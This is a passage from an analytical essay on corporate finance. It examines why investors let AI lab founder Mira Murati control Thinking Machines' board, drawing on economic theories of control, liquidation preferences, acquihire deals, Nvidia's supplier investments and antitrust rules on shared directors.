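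Control can also bring the founder money later, because investors may have to pay for her consent to a sale, as the Series A fund might at Larkspur. In Aghion and Bolton's theory, founder control leads to good decisions because investors can pay the founder to change her mind, whereas if investors had control, a founder without cash could not pay them to change theirs.

### What happened when investors became cautious

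If founders have control because investors are competing for deals, founders should get less of it in new deals when the competition fades. Crypto start-ups went through such a change in 2022.

During the boom, crypto investors often gave up board seats. Kruppa (2022), in *Venture capitalists pass on board seats to secure deals*, reports that the start-up Magic Eden received eight offers for a large early round, only one of which included a request for a board seat. The crypto investment firm Paradigm led the $27 million round and stayed off the board. PitchBook's data covered more than 400 crypto companies that had raised a Series A in the previous three years but had not yet raised another round. Half had only one or two directors, while most start-ups in other industries had at least three by that stage.

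The crypto exchange FTX raised more than $1.8 billion in about a year without giving any investor a board seat. Its directors were its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, another executive and a lawyer in Antigua and Barbuda. The sum was close to what Thinking Machines raised, although FTX already had a profitable business. Kruppa mentions that investors may also have stayed off crypto boards to avoid legal liability for risky projects, so competition may not explain all of these cases.

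Crypto prices then fell sharply. In August 2022, David Pakman of the crypto investment firm CoinFund told Fortune (2022) that investors no longer made unsolicited offers or finished their checks on a company in 48 hours. FTX collapsed in November, and crypto venture funding that quarter was the lowest in two years, according to Fortune (2023). The Information later reported that some investors who had not pushed for board seats or audited accounts during the boom were now demanding both. Some also wanted start-ups to hire part-time finance chiefs.

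The leverage explanation predicts this, but the FTX scandal could have had the same effect. Investors had just seen a company with no investor on its board collapse. During the collapse, one investor told Fortune (2022) that the affair made board seats more important. Investors might have asked for more oversight even if competition for deals had not fallen.

The wider start-up market is a cleaner test because terms there tightened before FTX failed. On 1 November 2022, Stevens reported that investors were getting more power on boards as well as lower valuations. Waltter Kulvik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told him that since August funds had been signing deals with liquidation preferences of at least 1.5 times their investment. At 1.5 times, a fund that put in $20 million would take the first $30 million from a sale. Investors also wanted vetoes they could use without the founders'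 agreement, and lower limits on what a company could spend without asking the board.

Butler welcomed the change in 2022, though three years later he would defend Murati's terms as understandable. Fewer funds were joining each round, so Thomvest often got its own board seat instead of sharing one. Butler said some founders accepted worse terms to keep the same headline price, which in effect lowered the real price. His and Kulvik's accounts are anecdotal, but they fit the idea that investors and founders bargain over control as well as price, since investors gave up control to win deals during the boom and founders conceded it in the slump to protect their valuations.

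The slump also suggests that unspent capital is a poor measure of founders' leverage. Ryan reported in *Crypto Startup Investors Go Bargain Hunting* that global venture funding for crypto companies had fallen by 78 per cent in a year, even though crypto funds still had plenty of money. They had become much less willing to spend it on new rounds, and some were buying existing shares cheaply instead. Founders gain leverage when several investors want the same deal at the same time. That may be why Ewens and Malenko's measure of regional capital worked so poorly, and it means AI founders could lose much of their leverage while funds still have trillions of dollars to invest.

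Founders can keep control after they lose leverage, though. Goodwin warns that terms agreed at "moments of peak leverage" tend to outlast the conditions that produced them. The tougher terms of 2022 applied to companies that had to raise money then. Companies that had raised enough during the boom could wait, so their founders could keep their existing terms.

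## The view that control should stay with the person the company depends on

Competition among investors explains why Murati could get good terms, but not why she would choose control of the board over a higher valuation. Perhaps control is worth more to her than to the investors. If the lab would lose most of its value without her, they give up little by agreeing not to fire her, and she can plan years of research without worrying about losing her job. Both sides might then prefer founder control even if only one fund had wanted the deal.

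### What investors have left if the founder leaves

A company can own computers, cash and trained models, but not its researchers' skills. Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, study an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but cannot commit to staying with the project. If she quits, the investor gets the assets and whatever a replacement can earn with them, minus the replacement's wages.

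Hart and Moore (1991), in an earlier version of the article, give the example of a project that earns 10 a year with the entrepreneur and nothing without her. Suppose she promises the investor 8 a year for two years. The investor can count on the first payment because it can seize the whole 10 if she refuses to pay. At the start of the second year, though, she can threaten to quit before earning anything. They then renegotiate and split the 10 equally, so the investor gets 5. If a replacement could earn 6 with the same assets, the investor would insist on 6. An investor who expects this puts in less at the start, and some profitable projects never raise the money they need.

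This is a model of loans, in which the investor has no say until the entrepreneur quits or defaults. But investors who vote to dismiss a founder end up in a similar position, because the lab loses her and any researchers who follow her. Suppose a lab is worth $6 billion with its founder in charge. Under a better chief executive, it would be worth $8 billion if the researchers stayed, but only $1.5 billion if most of them left. Dismissing the founder would then raise the lab's expected value only if the chance of keeping the researchers were above 69 per cent.

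The right to dismiss her is worth more when the lab is doing badly. If the lab were worth only $2 billion under her, investors would gain on average by dismissing her even with just an 8 per cent chance of keeping the researchers, because they would have little to lose. So even investors who expect never to use the right should want something in return for giving it up.

Justin Stevens, the founder of Overlap Holdings, told Garfinkle that terms like Murati's sometimes only formalize power the founder already has. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) similarly argues that chief executives whom people see as uniquely valuable have a lot of power over their boards, and that this power does not come from formal influence over who becomes a director.

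Murati would have had little reason to ask for the terms if they did nothing more than this. They could also preserve her control if her informal power fades. Once a lab has a working product, trained models and employees who know how to improve them, it may be able to carry on without her. Her threat to leave would then matter less, but she would keep her extra votes unless they expired. Investors who accept founder control because the lab depends on her may also be accepting it for years after it stops depending on her.

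### Who should decide whether to sell

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, start from the premise that a contract cannot cover every future decision, so someone must have the right to make the decisions it leaves out. In their model, the investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur, who has none of her own, also cares about the private benefits of control. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, says these benefits can include personal satisfaction and a better reputation, but also the ability to hire incompetent friends.

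Suppose a lab can either continue its research or sell itself. Continuing is worth 100 to the investors and 30 to the founder in private benefits, or 130 in total. For simplicity, all the money from a sale goes to the investors.

| Offer for the lab | Better choice | If investors have control | If the founder has control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | Continue (130) | They sell | She continues |
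| 150 | Sell (150) | They sell | She sells, if they pay her at least 30 |

A sale at 110 destroys 20 of value, but the investors would vote for it because they would gain 10. The founder would willingly pay them 10 to stop, but she has no cash and cannot transfer her enjoyment of the research to them. At 150, selling is the better choice. A founder in control would refuse at first, but the investors gain 50 from the sale and can pay her 30 to agree. Founder control therefore leads to the better choice at both prices.

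The investors will still fund the lab only if they expect to break even. If the two offers are equally likely, they receive 130 on average when they have control. When the founder has control, they receive 100 after the low offer and at most 120 after the high one, for an average of at most 110. If the research costs 120, they will insist on control, even though founder control would create more total value (140 on average, compared with 130). If it costs 100, they can let her decide and still break even. Founder control is therefore easiest to justify when investors expect a large return compared with what they put in.

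Aghion and Bolton's main result is that the best contract may make control depend on later events. In this example, the founder could keep control unless a buyer offered at least 150, when the investors could sell without paying her. The lab would still make the better choice each time, and the investors would receive 125 on average, enough to cover a cost of 120. According to *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a later comment with the same title as Aghion and Bolton's paper, the general result holds only under an additional condition.

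Investors often use contracts of this kind. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture investments in 119 companies. Under some of the contracts, investors took control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. *The Law of Contingent Control in Venture Capital* (Pereira, 2023) describes the same pattern, in which founders gain decision-making power when the company meets expectations and lose it when it falls short.

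Murati's vote has no reported condition of this kind. Conditions are harder to write for a pre-product lab because it has no earnings to measure, but a contract could still use a date, a product launch or the amount of cash left. The price conditions in Goodwin's guide would not serve this purpose, because they do not let investors force a sale. Aghion and Bolton's theory therefore supports giving a founder control at the start more than it supports letting her keep it whatever happens.

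The example also depends on the founder having nothing to pay investors with. Murati and the rest of the founding team probably owned most of a company that investors valued at $12 billion. A founder with that stake could give investors shares worth 10 to turn down the sale at 110, so she might not need control to protect her research. But shares would not persuade investors who wanted to sell because they had stopped believing in her plan.

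### When investors cannot judge the plan

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue that founders want control so they can carry out plans whose value they cannot prove to anyone else. They define an "idiosyncratic vision" as a strategy that the founder sincerely believes will earn more than the market return. Her belief may rest on experience or intuition that outsiders cannot check. Unlike Aghion and Bolton's founder, who enjoys benefits that investors never share, she expects her plan to make all the shareholders richer.

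Aghion and Bolton had started with a similar idea. Their first model assumed that entrepreneurs were more optimistic than investors about risky projects, according to a recollection by Bolton that Goshen and Hamdani quote. Other economists almost unanimously advised them to drop that assumption, so they used private benefits instead.

Disagreements often come up partway through a project. If a lab misses a deadline, its investors may not know whether the founder has hit a temporary obstacle, is pursuing a bad plan, or knows the work has failed and wants to keep her job. More information may not settle the question if she and the investors interpret it differently.

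Henry Ford clashed with investors at his first two companies. Investors controlled the first, the Detroit Automobile Company, and wanted to start selling cars while he was still perfecting the design. They eventually shut it down. At the second, the Henry Ford Company, he again resisted going straight into production, and the investors replaced him. He insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great successes in business history.

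Ford's story is less favourable to founders than it first appears. After his second set of investors replaced him, they renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge this and say the story is meant to show why founders value control, not that founders are always right.

When a founder and investors disagree about what a company is worth, control can determine whether it is sold, because neither side can afford to buy the other's consent. Suppose a founder owns 30 per cent of a lab, investors own the rest, and a buyer offers $20 billion. The founder thinks the lab is worth $50 billion, while the investors think it is worth $12 billion.

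The investors would receive $14 billion for shares they value at $8.4 billion, a gain of $5.6 billion. The founder would receive $6 billion for shares she values at $15 billion. If she has control, she would want at least $9 billion extra to agree, which is more than the investors would gain. If they have control, offering them every share she owns would not change their minds, because they value her stake at only $3.6 billion.

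This helps explain why a founder might accept a lower price to keep control. She expects to lose a great deal if investors can overrule her, while they may not expect to lose much by leaving her in control. Goshen and Hamdani add that a founder's career is tied to one company, whereas investors spread their money across many. She may therefore value the freedom to follow her plan more than they value protection against her mistakes.

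An investor who finds this view convincing may still have no way to tell a visionary founder from one who is wrong. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warns that a founder may pursue a costly, fanciful plan that increases her personal impact but exposes the company to too much risk. No reasonable payment would persuade a founder who believes in a bad plan to give it up, so she could be harder to stop than one who only wants to keep her job.

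Goshen and Hamdani, who write about public companies, also prefer a different arrangement from the one at Thinking Machines. They favour a controlling shareholder who owns a large part of the business, because she then bears much of the loss from a bad decision. They say dual-class shares leave investors highly exposed to mismanagement and self-dealing, because the founder can keep control with a smaller stake. Murati and her team probably had a large stake in 2025, but they could keep control even if it shrank.

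### How often successful start-ups replace their founders

All these arguments are stronger if the company really depends on its founder. Venture capitalists have long debated whether to bet on the jockey (the managers) or the horse (the business). Arthur Rock, an early investor in Apple, emphasised the managers. Don Valentine of Sequoia invested in the networking company Cisco because its market was huge, although many other funds had considered the team weak and turned it down.

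Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their stock-market listing, and 32 of them to an annual report about three years later. At each point they checked whether the company was still in the same line of business and whether the same people were running it.

| Unchanged since the business plan | At the listing | About three years later |
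| --- | --- | --- |
| Line of business | 98% | 100% |
| Chief executive | 72% | 44% |
| Next four top executives | 54% | 26% |

Only one company changed its line of business, moving from a new computing platform to an operating system. Many others broadened what they offered but stayed in their original markets. The share of companies that named the expertise of managers or employees as something that set them apart fell from 46 per cent in their business plans to 16 per cent by the time they listed.

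Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, at the margin, investors should put more weight on the business than on the team. A company with a good business could usually find new managers, but companies rarely replaced a bad idea with a good one. They did not conclude that management is unimportant. New chief executives received large shareholdings, which suggests that companies thought good managers were worth paying for.

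This seriously challenges the idea that only the founder can run the company, but the sample leaves out start-ups that failed before listing, including any that collapsed after dismissing an irreplaceable founder. So the study shows that successful companies often replaced their leaders, but not how many others failed after trying.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that companies with patents or important physical assets at the business plan stage were 23 percentage points less likely to have a founder as chief executive when they went public, and 44 points less likely three years later. The samples are small and the first estimate is only weakly significant, but the results fit Hart and Moore's argument that investors depend less on an entrepreneur when the assets are valuable without her.

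A new AI lab may be at an earlier stage than most of these companies were. The median company was nearly two years old when it wrote its business plan, and 56 per cent already had patents or important physical assets. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion within months of its founding, so it had less time to build anything that would keep its value without the founding team. It could buy computing equipment, but so could other labs.

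Trained models and research methods may later make the lab less dependent on its founders, even without patents. Kaplan and colleagues found that founders also tended to be less likely to remain chief executive at companies with important unpatented know-how, although the estimates were imprecise. They suggest that some of this know-how may belong to the organisation rather than to one person. But an AI model can become outdated quickly, and a lab may need the same researchers to build the next one.

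### One founder or a whole team

Hart and Moore's argument applies to anyone whose skills the company cannot replace. At an AI lab, that could include a dozen researchers as well as the founder, but Murati's reported board vote protects only her.

If the researchers joined because of Murati and would leave with her, protecting her position also helps keep the team together. But if they came for the computing, the pay or each other, they could leave while she remained in charge, as two co-founders and another member of the founding team did in January 2026. If researchers were leaving because of how she ran the lab, her extra votes could make the problem worse, because the other directors could not replace her.

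The 100-vote shares fit the idea of an indispensable team better, because they reportedly belong to the whole founding team. Investors who thought the lab's value lay in that team could have let its members jointly choose the director with the extra votes. That would have protected the team's research from outside interference without committing the investors to one leader. If Murati's colleagues help elect her, they may already have some power over who holds that seat.

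Goodwin describes terms that let a founder keep her board rights after she gives up her job. Her value to the lab cannot explain these terms either, because she could take her skills to a competitor and, unless her contract or her duties as a director stopped her, still outvote the board on who should replace her. Investors might have agreed to the terms because of her bargaining power when she negotiated the deal.

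## The view that investors are buying a large upside and want founders to take risks

A fund might also accept Murati's terms because it expected to lose little if she failed. Don Butler of Thomvest told Garfinkle that a buyer such as Microsoft might pay "one or two billion" for Thinking Machines in an acqui-hire, a purchase made mainly to get the staff. The liquidation preference would then return the investors' money. If the lab succeeded, the investors would own part of "the next Meta, the next Google". Butler compared this to buying an option, which can gain far more than it can lose.

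This argument works as long as another company is willing to pay well for Murati's team, even if she isn't the best person to run the lab.

### What founder control could cost the investor

Suppose an investor pays $2 billion for a sixth of a lab, with an ordinary liquidation preference, and the lab never issues more shares.

| What happens to the lab | Chance | Investor receives | Adds to expected return |
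| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes worth $200 billion | 10% | $33.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| A buyer rescues it for $2 billion | 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| It ends up worthless | 40% | Nothing | Nothing |

The expected return is about $4.3 billion, a little over twice the investment, and most of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the company becomes a giant. The preference contributes about $830 million, because without it the investor would get only a sixth of the price in a rescue sale.

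If the founder refuses every rescue sale and the lab then fails, the investor loses $1 billion of expected return. But founder control would make up for this if it raised the chance of the $200 billion outcome from 10 to 13 per cent. It might do so, perhaps, if the founder continued a research programme that another board would have cancelled. Nobody can estimate such chances to within three percentage points, so an investor who likes the founder can easily believe her control is worth the lost return.

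The rescue sale matters more to an investor who is less optimistic. If the chance of a rescue is 50 per cent, the investor breaks even with a 3 per cent chance of the large outcome, compared with 6 per cent if no rescue is possible.

The preference would take the whole $2 billion, so investors would probably offer the founder some of it to get her consent, as the Series A fund might at Larkspur. Broughman and Wansley describe how this worked at Trados, a translation software company, in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023). Investors held three of Trados's seven board seats. Their preferences came to $57.9 million, and the best likely price was about $60 million. The board promised three managers part of the proceeds, and the company sold for $60 million. The managers received $7.8 million, the investors $52.2 million and the common shareholders nothing.

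If the founder in the example took the same 13 per cent, she would receive $260 million, and the investor's expected return would fall by $130 million instead of $1 billion. A controlling founder could ask for more, because nobody could sell the lab without her consent. If she took half, the investor's expected return would fall by $500 million.

An investor who wants the upside may lose more from a founder who sells too early than from one who refuses every rescue. Suppose the founder owns 30 per cent of the lab and gets an offer of $15 billion before anyone knows whether the research will work. She can take $4.5 billion now or keep a 10 per cent chance of $60 billion. The gamble is worth $6 billion on average, but many people would take the cash. If she sells, the investor receives $2.5 billion instead of an expected $4.3 billion. That $1.8 billion loss is nearly twice the cost of refusing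 every rescue.

### Why a fund might want more risk than the founder

Broughman and Wansley base a theory of start-up governance on this difference in attitudes to risk. They think funds usually want more risk than founders do. This reverses the problem in the traditional account, where investors join boards partly to stop founders from gambling with the company's money.

A venture fund makes most of its money from one or two companies. Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which led Murati's round, published data from a large investor in venture funds. About 6 per cent of the investments produced about 60 per cent of the returns. The most successful funds had more losing investments than other funds, but the best investment in one of these funds typically returned about 70 times its cost. A fund that divides its money equally among 20 start-ups can lose everything on 19 and still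 triple its money if the other returns 60 times its cost.

Fund managers usually receive about 20 per cent of a fund's profits but do not share its losses, which gives them another reason to take risks. The pension funds and university endowments that supply the money also hold many other investments, whereas a founder may have most of her wealth, and several years of her career, in one company.

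Preferred stock can make a cautious founder more willing to take risks. In Broughman and Wansley's example, a start-up raises $20 million over two rounds, and the founder chooses between two strategies, each with four equally likely results.

| Strategy | Possible values of the company | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer | $12m, $20m, $25m or $75m | $33m |
| Riskier | $0, $0, $50m or $150m | $50m |

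The founder in the model values each extra dollar less as she gets richer. If the investors hold common stock, she chooses the safer strategy because it always leaves her something. But if they hold preferred stock that returns the first $20 million to them and gives them a share of the rest, she gets nothing in the two worst outcomes of either strategy, so she chooses the riskier one, which pays her much more in the other two.

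This example uses a more generous kind of preferred stock than Larkspur's investors had. Under the simpler kind, investors must choose between getting their money back and taking their share of the company. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that this choice can discourage risk-taking when the likely sale prices are close to the point where investors would switch from one to the other.

The preference encourages the founder to take risks but does not compensate her for them. A fund could pay more for its shares, which would leave her with more of the company, but the value of that extra stake would be very uncertain. In the model, one deal pays her $30 million on average, with a 50 per cent chance of nothing, and she would accept about $12.75 million in cash instead. This helps explain why a founder with several offers might prefer other benefits to a higher valuation.

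Broughman and Wansley argue that funds and founders therefore make an implicit bargain. The founder pursues a high-risk strategy, and the fund protects her from some of the consequences:

- If the company grows, she can sell some of her shares early.
- If it struggles, she keeps her job.
- If it fails, the fund helps arrange a soft landing, such as an acqui-hire or a new job.

The two sides can't write all this into a contract, so founders rely on the fund's reputation for treating other founders well.

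Broughman and Wansley's model compares offers from two funds, one that would replace a struggling founder and one that would leave her in charge. Replacing her makes the company more valuable, but she loses the satisfaction of running it. They chose numbers that made the two offers almost equally attractive to her. If the fund that would leave her in charge also buys $2 million of her shares when the company is doing well, its offer is worth $17.2 million to her instead of $14.7 million. Her expected payout stays the same, but she bears less risk. Early cash is therefore a strong alternative to board control for making a cautious founder bolder.

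Murati's weighted vote fits only part of this bargain. It makes her job security a legal right instead of an informal promise, but no reported term of the deal requires her to take risks in return. Her investors could refuse to help her sell shares, but the lab already has $2 billion, and she could still use her control to run it more cautiously than they want, or to sell it early if they have no veto.

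### Evidence that funds make this bargain

Investors have become less willing to remove founders. Broughman and Wansley cite a study from the mid-1990s in which 40 per cent of founders serving as chief executive lost the job within 40 months. Among start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, about 15 per cent replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. Investors also control fewer boards than they did in the early 2000s.

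Some funds advertise this approach. Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has a policy of not replacing founders, and Andreessen Horowitz has made protecting founders who are chief executives central to its strategy. Founders also commonly get cash early by selling some of their shares. In 2021 a partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said that half of Series A and Series B deals included such sales.

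But founders could have won all these benefits because funds were competing for deals. The theory's more distinctive claim, that investors push founders to take risks, is supported mostly by anecdotes. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance start-up Zenefits, recalled that when he told the Andreessen Horowitz partner on his board that he planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014, the partner said he should aim for five times as many. Zenefits later got into trouble with regulators for letting unlicensed staff sell insurance.

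Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and partner at the venture firm Greylock, has given similar advice in public. He tells start-ups to put speed ahead of efficiency and to leave some long-term risks alone until they threaten the company. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that they cannot observe what investors say in private or which safer strategies a company rejected.

Good Technology, a mobile security company, is a better-documented case because its shareholders went to court. Its board turned down an $825 million offer made in March 2015, expecting the company to be worth $1 billion to $1.2 billion after a stock-market listing. After disappointing results, one investor on the board urged a quick sale, but another said he would not sell for less than $1.5 billion. BlackBerry bought the company that September for $425 million, of which common shareholders received $40 million.

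Investors who control a board may also refuse a sensible offer in the hope of a much larger one. In an email produced in the lawsuit, a colleague reassured the director who had held out for $1.5 billion that "it only takes a few great wins to make a great fund". Investors may therefore give up less protection by accepting founder control than the worked example suggests, since they might have gambled on a bigger success anyway.

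The theory explains less well why founder control became more common. Venture returns were already very uneven in 1990, when investors still regularly replaced founders. Broughman and Wansley point out that start-ups now stay private for longer, so founders have large fortunes they can't easily sell, but that can't explain why Murati got control in her lab's first year. Their model also assumes that many funds compete for a few good founders, so it adds to the competition explanation more than it replaces it.

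It is also unclear whether founder control makes a huge success more likely. Broughman and Wansley cite research showing that replacing founders increases the chance of a stock-market listing or an attractive sale. If the same is true of AI labs, founder control could reduce the 10 per cent chance in the worked example instead of raising it to 13 per cent.

### Who bears the cost if the bet fails

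A fund with many investments can survive the failure of one, and the founder may already have sold some shares. Others may bear the extra risk without compensation. Employees often accept shares as part of their pay without knowing what the founder and investors have agreed. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder-Friendly*, a summary of Broughman and Wansley's article, notes that employees have fewer ways to reduce their exposure than angel investors, the individuals who back companies early. Angels can spread their money across several companies.

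The public can lose too. Broughman and Wansley argue that some harms appear only after the investors have sold their shares, and others fall on victims whom the company has no money left to compensate. They call these "unbargained-for risks" in their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*. They doubt that any simple policy could prevent such harms without also discouraging useful risk-taking.

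Investors can profit from a company whose plans collapse. The venture firm Benchmark made hundreds of millions of dollars on WeWork, the office-rental company, although WeWork had to abandon its first attempt at a stock-market listing. Sophisticated investors may therefore accept a founder's control because the gamble is good for them, so employees and the public can infer little from that acceptance about whether the control is safe.

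### How well the preference protects investors

Butler's argument holds only if a buyer pays enough to return the investors' money and that payment reaches them. A liquidation preference applies only if the company winds up or an event its charter treats as equivalent occurs. The model investors' agreement from NVCA (2025) calls such an event a "Deemed Liquidation Event" and leaves the definition to the charter. The definition commonly includes mergers in which the existing shareholders lose their majority, and sales or exclusive licences of substantially all the company's assets.

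Even a sale that meets the definition may not pay investors immediately, because a buyer of a lab's assets pays the lab itself, which may continue to exist. Under charter wording reproduced by Law Insider, a contract database, a company that has not dissolved within 90 days of such an event must notify its preferred shareholders.

Later funding rounds also weaken the protection. If Thinking Machines raised the further $6 billion that Dina reported it was discussing, and the new shares had ordinary preferences, a buyer would have to pay about $8 billion to return everyone's money. In a $2 billion rescue, the investors from 2025 would recover $500 million if all the preferences ranked equally, and nothing if the new investors ranked first.

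The investors' potential upside has grown. In *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*, The Information reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. At that price, a sixth of the company would be worth about $6.7 billion, more than three times what the investors paid. That gain is still on paper, but a badly timed sale would now lose them much more than they could recover through their liquidation preference.

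A rival can also hire a lab's researchers without buying the lab. According to the Russian news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), a third of the Thinking Machines team had left by November, some of them for Meta. A preference pays investors nothing when staff change jobs. The $40 billion valuation suggests that prospective investors still see great value in the lab, but Butler's rescue would be worth less if a buyer could hire the people it wanted one at a time.

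Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, explains why technology companies used to buy whole start-ups to get their engineers. Founders gained more prestige from selling a company than from quitting it, wanted their investors to feel fairly treated, and could pay less tax on money they received for their shares than on salary. Large companies now often hire the key staff and license the technology instead, which is faster and can avoid a competition review.

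Investors have still recovered their money in several of these deals. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection AI about $650 million in 2024 and hired almost all its staff. Inflection's earlier investors were due 1.5 times their money and its later ones 1.1 times. Those returns would total about $1.8 billion, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from cash Inflection had not spent. Adept AI's investors got back the $414 million they had put in. According to Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, investors also received money when Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its founders and core team, while recent employees initially got nothing.

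These cases support Butler's guess about what a buyer would pay, but they leave out labs that found no buyer. The investors also depended more on negotiation than on their formal rights. Hutchinson notes that such deals are not formally acquisitions, so they do not usually trigger investors' vetoes over a sale. Many of the licences are non-exclusive, so they may also fall outside the usual definition of a liquidation event.

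Hutchinson suggests extending that definition to cover these deals, or giving investors a veto over anything that has the effect of a sale. EquityZen, a marketplace for private company shares, says some start-ups have begun to count a major technology licence combined with a staff transfer as a liquidation event. Even then, the preference would not cover money the buyer pays directly to the people it hires. If a buyer spent $1.5 billion on pay packages for a lab's researchers and $500 million on a licence, the investors could claim at most the $500 million and whatever else the lab had left.

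## Why some investors do not want a board seat

Some of Thinking Machines' investors may not mind that Murati can outvote the board, because they never wanted to sit on it. A seat brings legal duties, takes a partner's time, and can make backing other labs harder. Some investors also have other ways to influence a lab.

An investor may also have no seat because the company refused to give it one, which looks the same from outside as never having asked. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning the investors, and he returned within days. The Information then reported that OpenAI did not expect to offer seats on its new board to Microsoft, Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital or Sequoia Capital. The dismissal had given these investors an obvious reason to want a seat.

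### Suppliers that also own shares

Chipmakers and cloud companies are the most likely to be content without a board seat, since they can profit from a lab's purchases as well as its shares. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shareholdings grew from about $7 billion to $99 billion in the year to July 2026. About half was in private companies, many of which buy its chips. Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into leading AI labs, including $30 billion into OpenAI. It has also taken a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, which still has no product. The lab says the money will let it expand its computing tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

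Suppose a chipmaker invests $3 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $2 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $600 million to make. The chipmaker earns $1.4 billion on the sale. If the lab then fails and its shares become worthless, the chipmaker loses $1.6 billion, whereas a venture fund with the same investment would lose all $3 billion. This assumes that the investment led to extra sales. If the lab would have bought the chips anyway, or the chipmaker could have sold them to someone else, the investment is as risky for the chipmaker as for the fund.

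An investor that is also a supplier, such as a chipmaker, may also want the founder to spend more freely than a fund would like. A fund's director might object if the founder planned to spend most of the lab's cash on computing, but the chipmaker would receive much of that money.

In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, starting in early 2027, and that Nvidia had made a "significant investment". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing costs roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. In the funding talks reported that September, Nvidia would have provided about half of the new money ($2.5 billion to $3 billion). Even if Huang's estimate is much too high for this project, Nvidia could receive several times as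 much from chip sales as it invests.

Nvidia's part of the round would buy about 6 per cent of Murati's company at a valuation of $40 billion before the investment. Dina reports that Accel, not Nvidia, was in talks to lead. An investor that provides half the money in a round can often get a board seat if it wants one, and giving Nvidia a seat would not necessarily threaten Murati's control. So if Nvidia joins the round without a seat, it probably did not push hard for one. But Murati might not want a company that supplies all her main competitors to hear her plans.

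A supply contract gives Nvidia some influence without a vote. A lab that needs chips by a certain date cares about its place in the queue, the price and whether it can pay later. Thinking Machines and Nvidia also plan to design systems for training and running models on Nvidia's chips, which could make switching suppliers expensive. Nvidia's bargaining power is greatest before the lab signs an order or when the lab needs more chips, because a signed contract obliges Nvidia to deliver. Nvidia could affect how much computing the lab gets and when, but it could not directly replace Murati or force her to sell the company.

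### The law against shared directors

Investors who back several labs have another reason to avoid board seats. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law from 1914, forbids one person from being a director of two competing companies. *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) explains that nobody has to prove that the overlap harmed competition.

The law is less clear when two partners at the same investment firm sit on the boards of competing companies, one on each. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, argue that the firm can count as a director of both companies. Courts have not settled this. A court in the 1970s called the argument a "novel theory" and did not rule on it, while a court in 2003 accepted that it could apply if the directors were acting as the firm's agents.

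Selling chips to a lab would probably not bar Nvidia from taking a seat on its board under Section 8 of the Clayton Act. Miles and colleagues note that the rule covers competitors but not buyers and sellers. Nvidia would have more of a problem if it put employees on the boards of two competing labs.

The law also has exceptions that matter for a lab without products. The U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024) allows a shared director if either company's competing sales in its last financial year were below a threshold, which the FTC set at $5,440,200 for 2026. Thinking Machines had nothing on sale when it raised its $2 billion, so Section 8 would have allowed someone to sit on both its board and OpenAI's. A director who becomes ineligible because the lab's sales have grown can generally stay for another year. Another exception applies if competing sales make up less than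 2 per cent of either company's total. A technology company with sales of $300 billion could therefore share a director with a lab if its sales of products that compete with the lab's were below $6 billion.

Venture funds do not seem to have worried much about the rule. Miles and colleagues studied companies with at least five known directors. In 9.9 per cent of them, an investor had one employee on the company's board and another on a direct competitor's. Gerut and Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, found similar overlaps at Sequoia, Iconiq and Bessemer Venture Partners.

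*Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors* (Sisco and Mascarenhas, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating Andreessen Horowitz because its partners sit on the boards of Databricks and Fivetran, two data companies that partly compete. The investigation was nearly a year old in August 2026, so it probably began after the firm had invested in Thinking Machines, too late to explain the terms the firm accepted. Such cases usually end with a director resigning, which is a mild penalty. *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (Axios, 2026) suggests that venture firms might respond by taking even fewer board seats, and adds that Andreessen Horowitz originally planned to take none.

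Contracts with other labs may do more to discourage investors from taking board seats than Section 8 of the Clayton Act does. According to TechCrunch, Altman acknowledged under oath in 2025 that OpenAI had warned investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose it if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. Joining a competitor's board would presumably count as non-passive. A fund that wanted to keep this access while investing in Murati's lab, Thinking Machines, would have had a reason to stay off its board, even before the lab had any sales. Andreessen Horowitz has backed both companies, but it is not publicly known whether this condition applied to it.

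### Microsoft's observer seat

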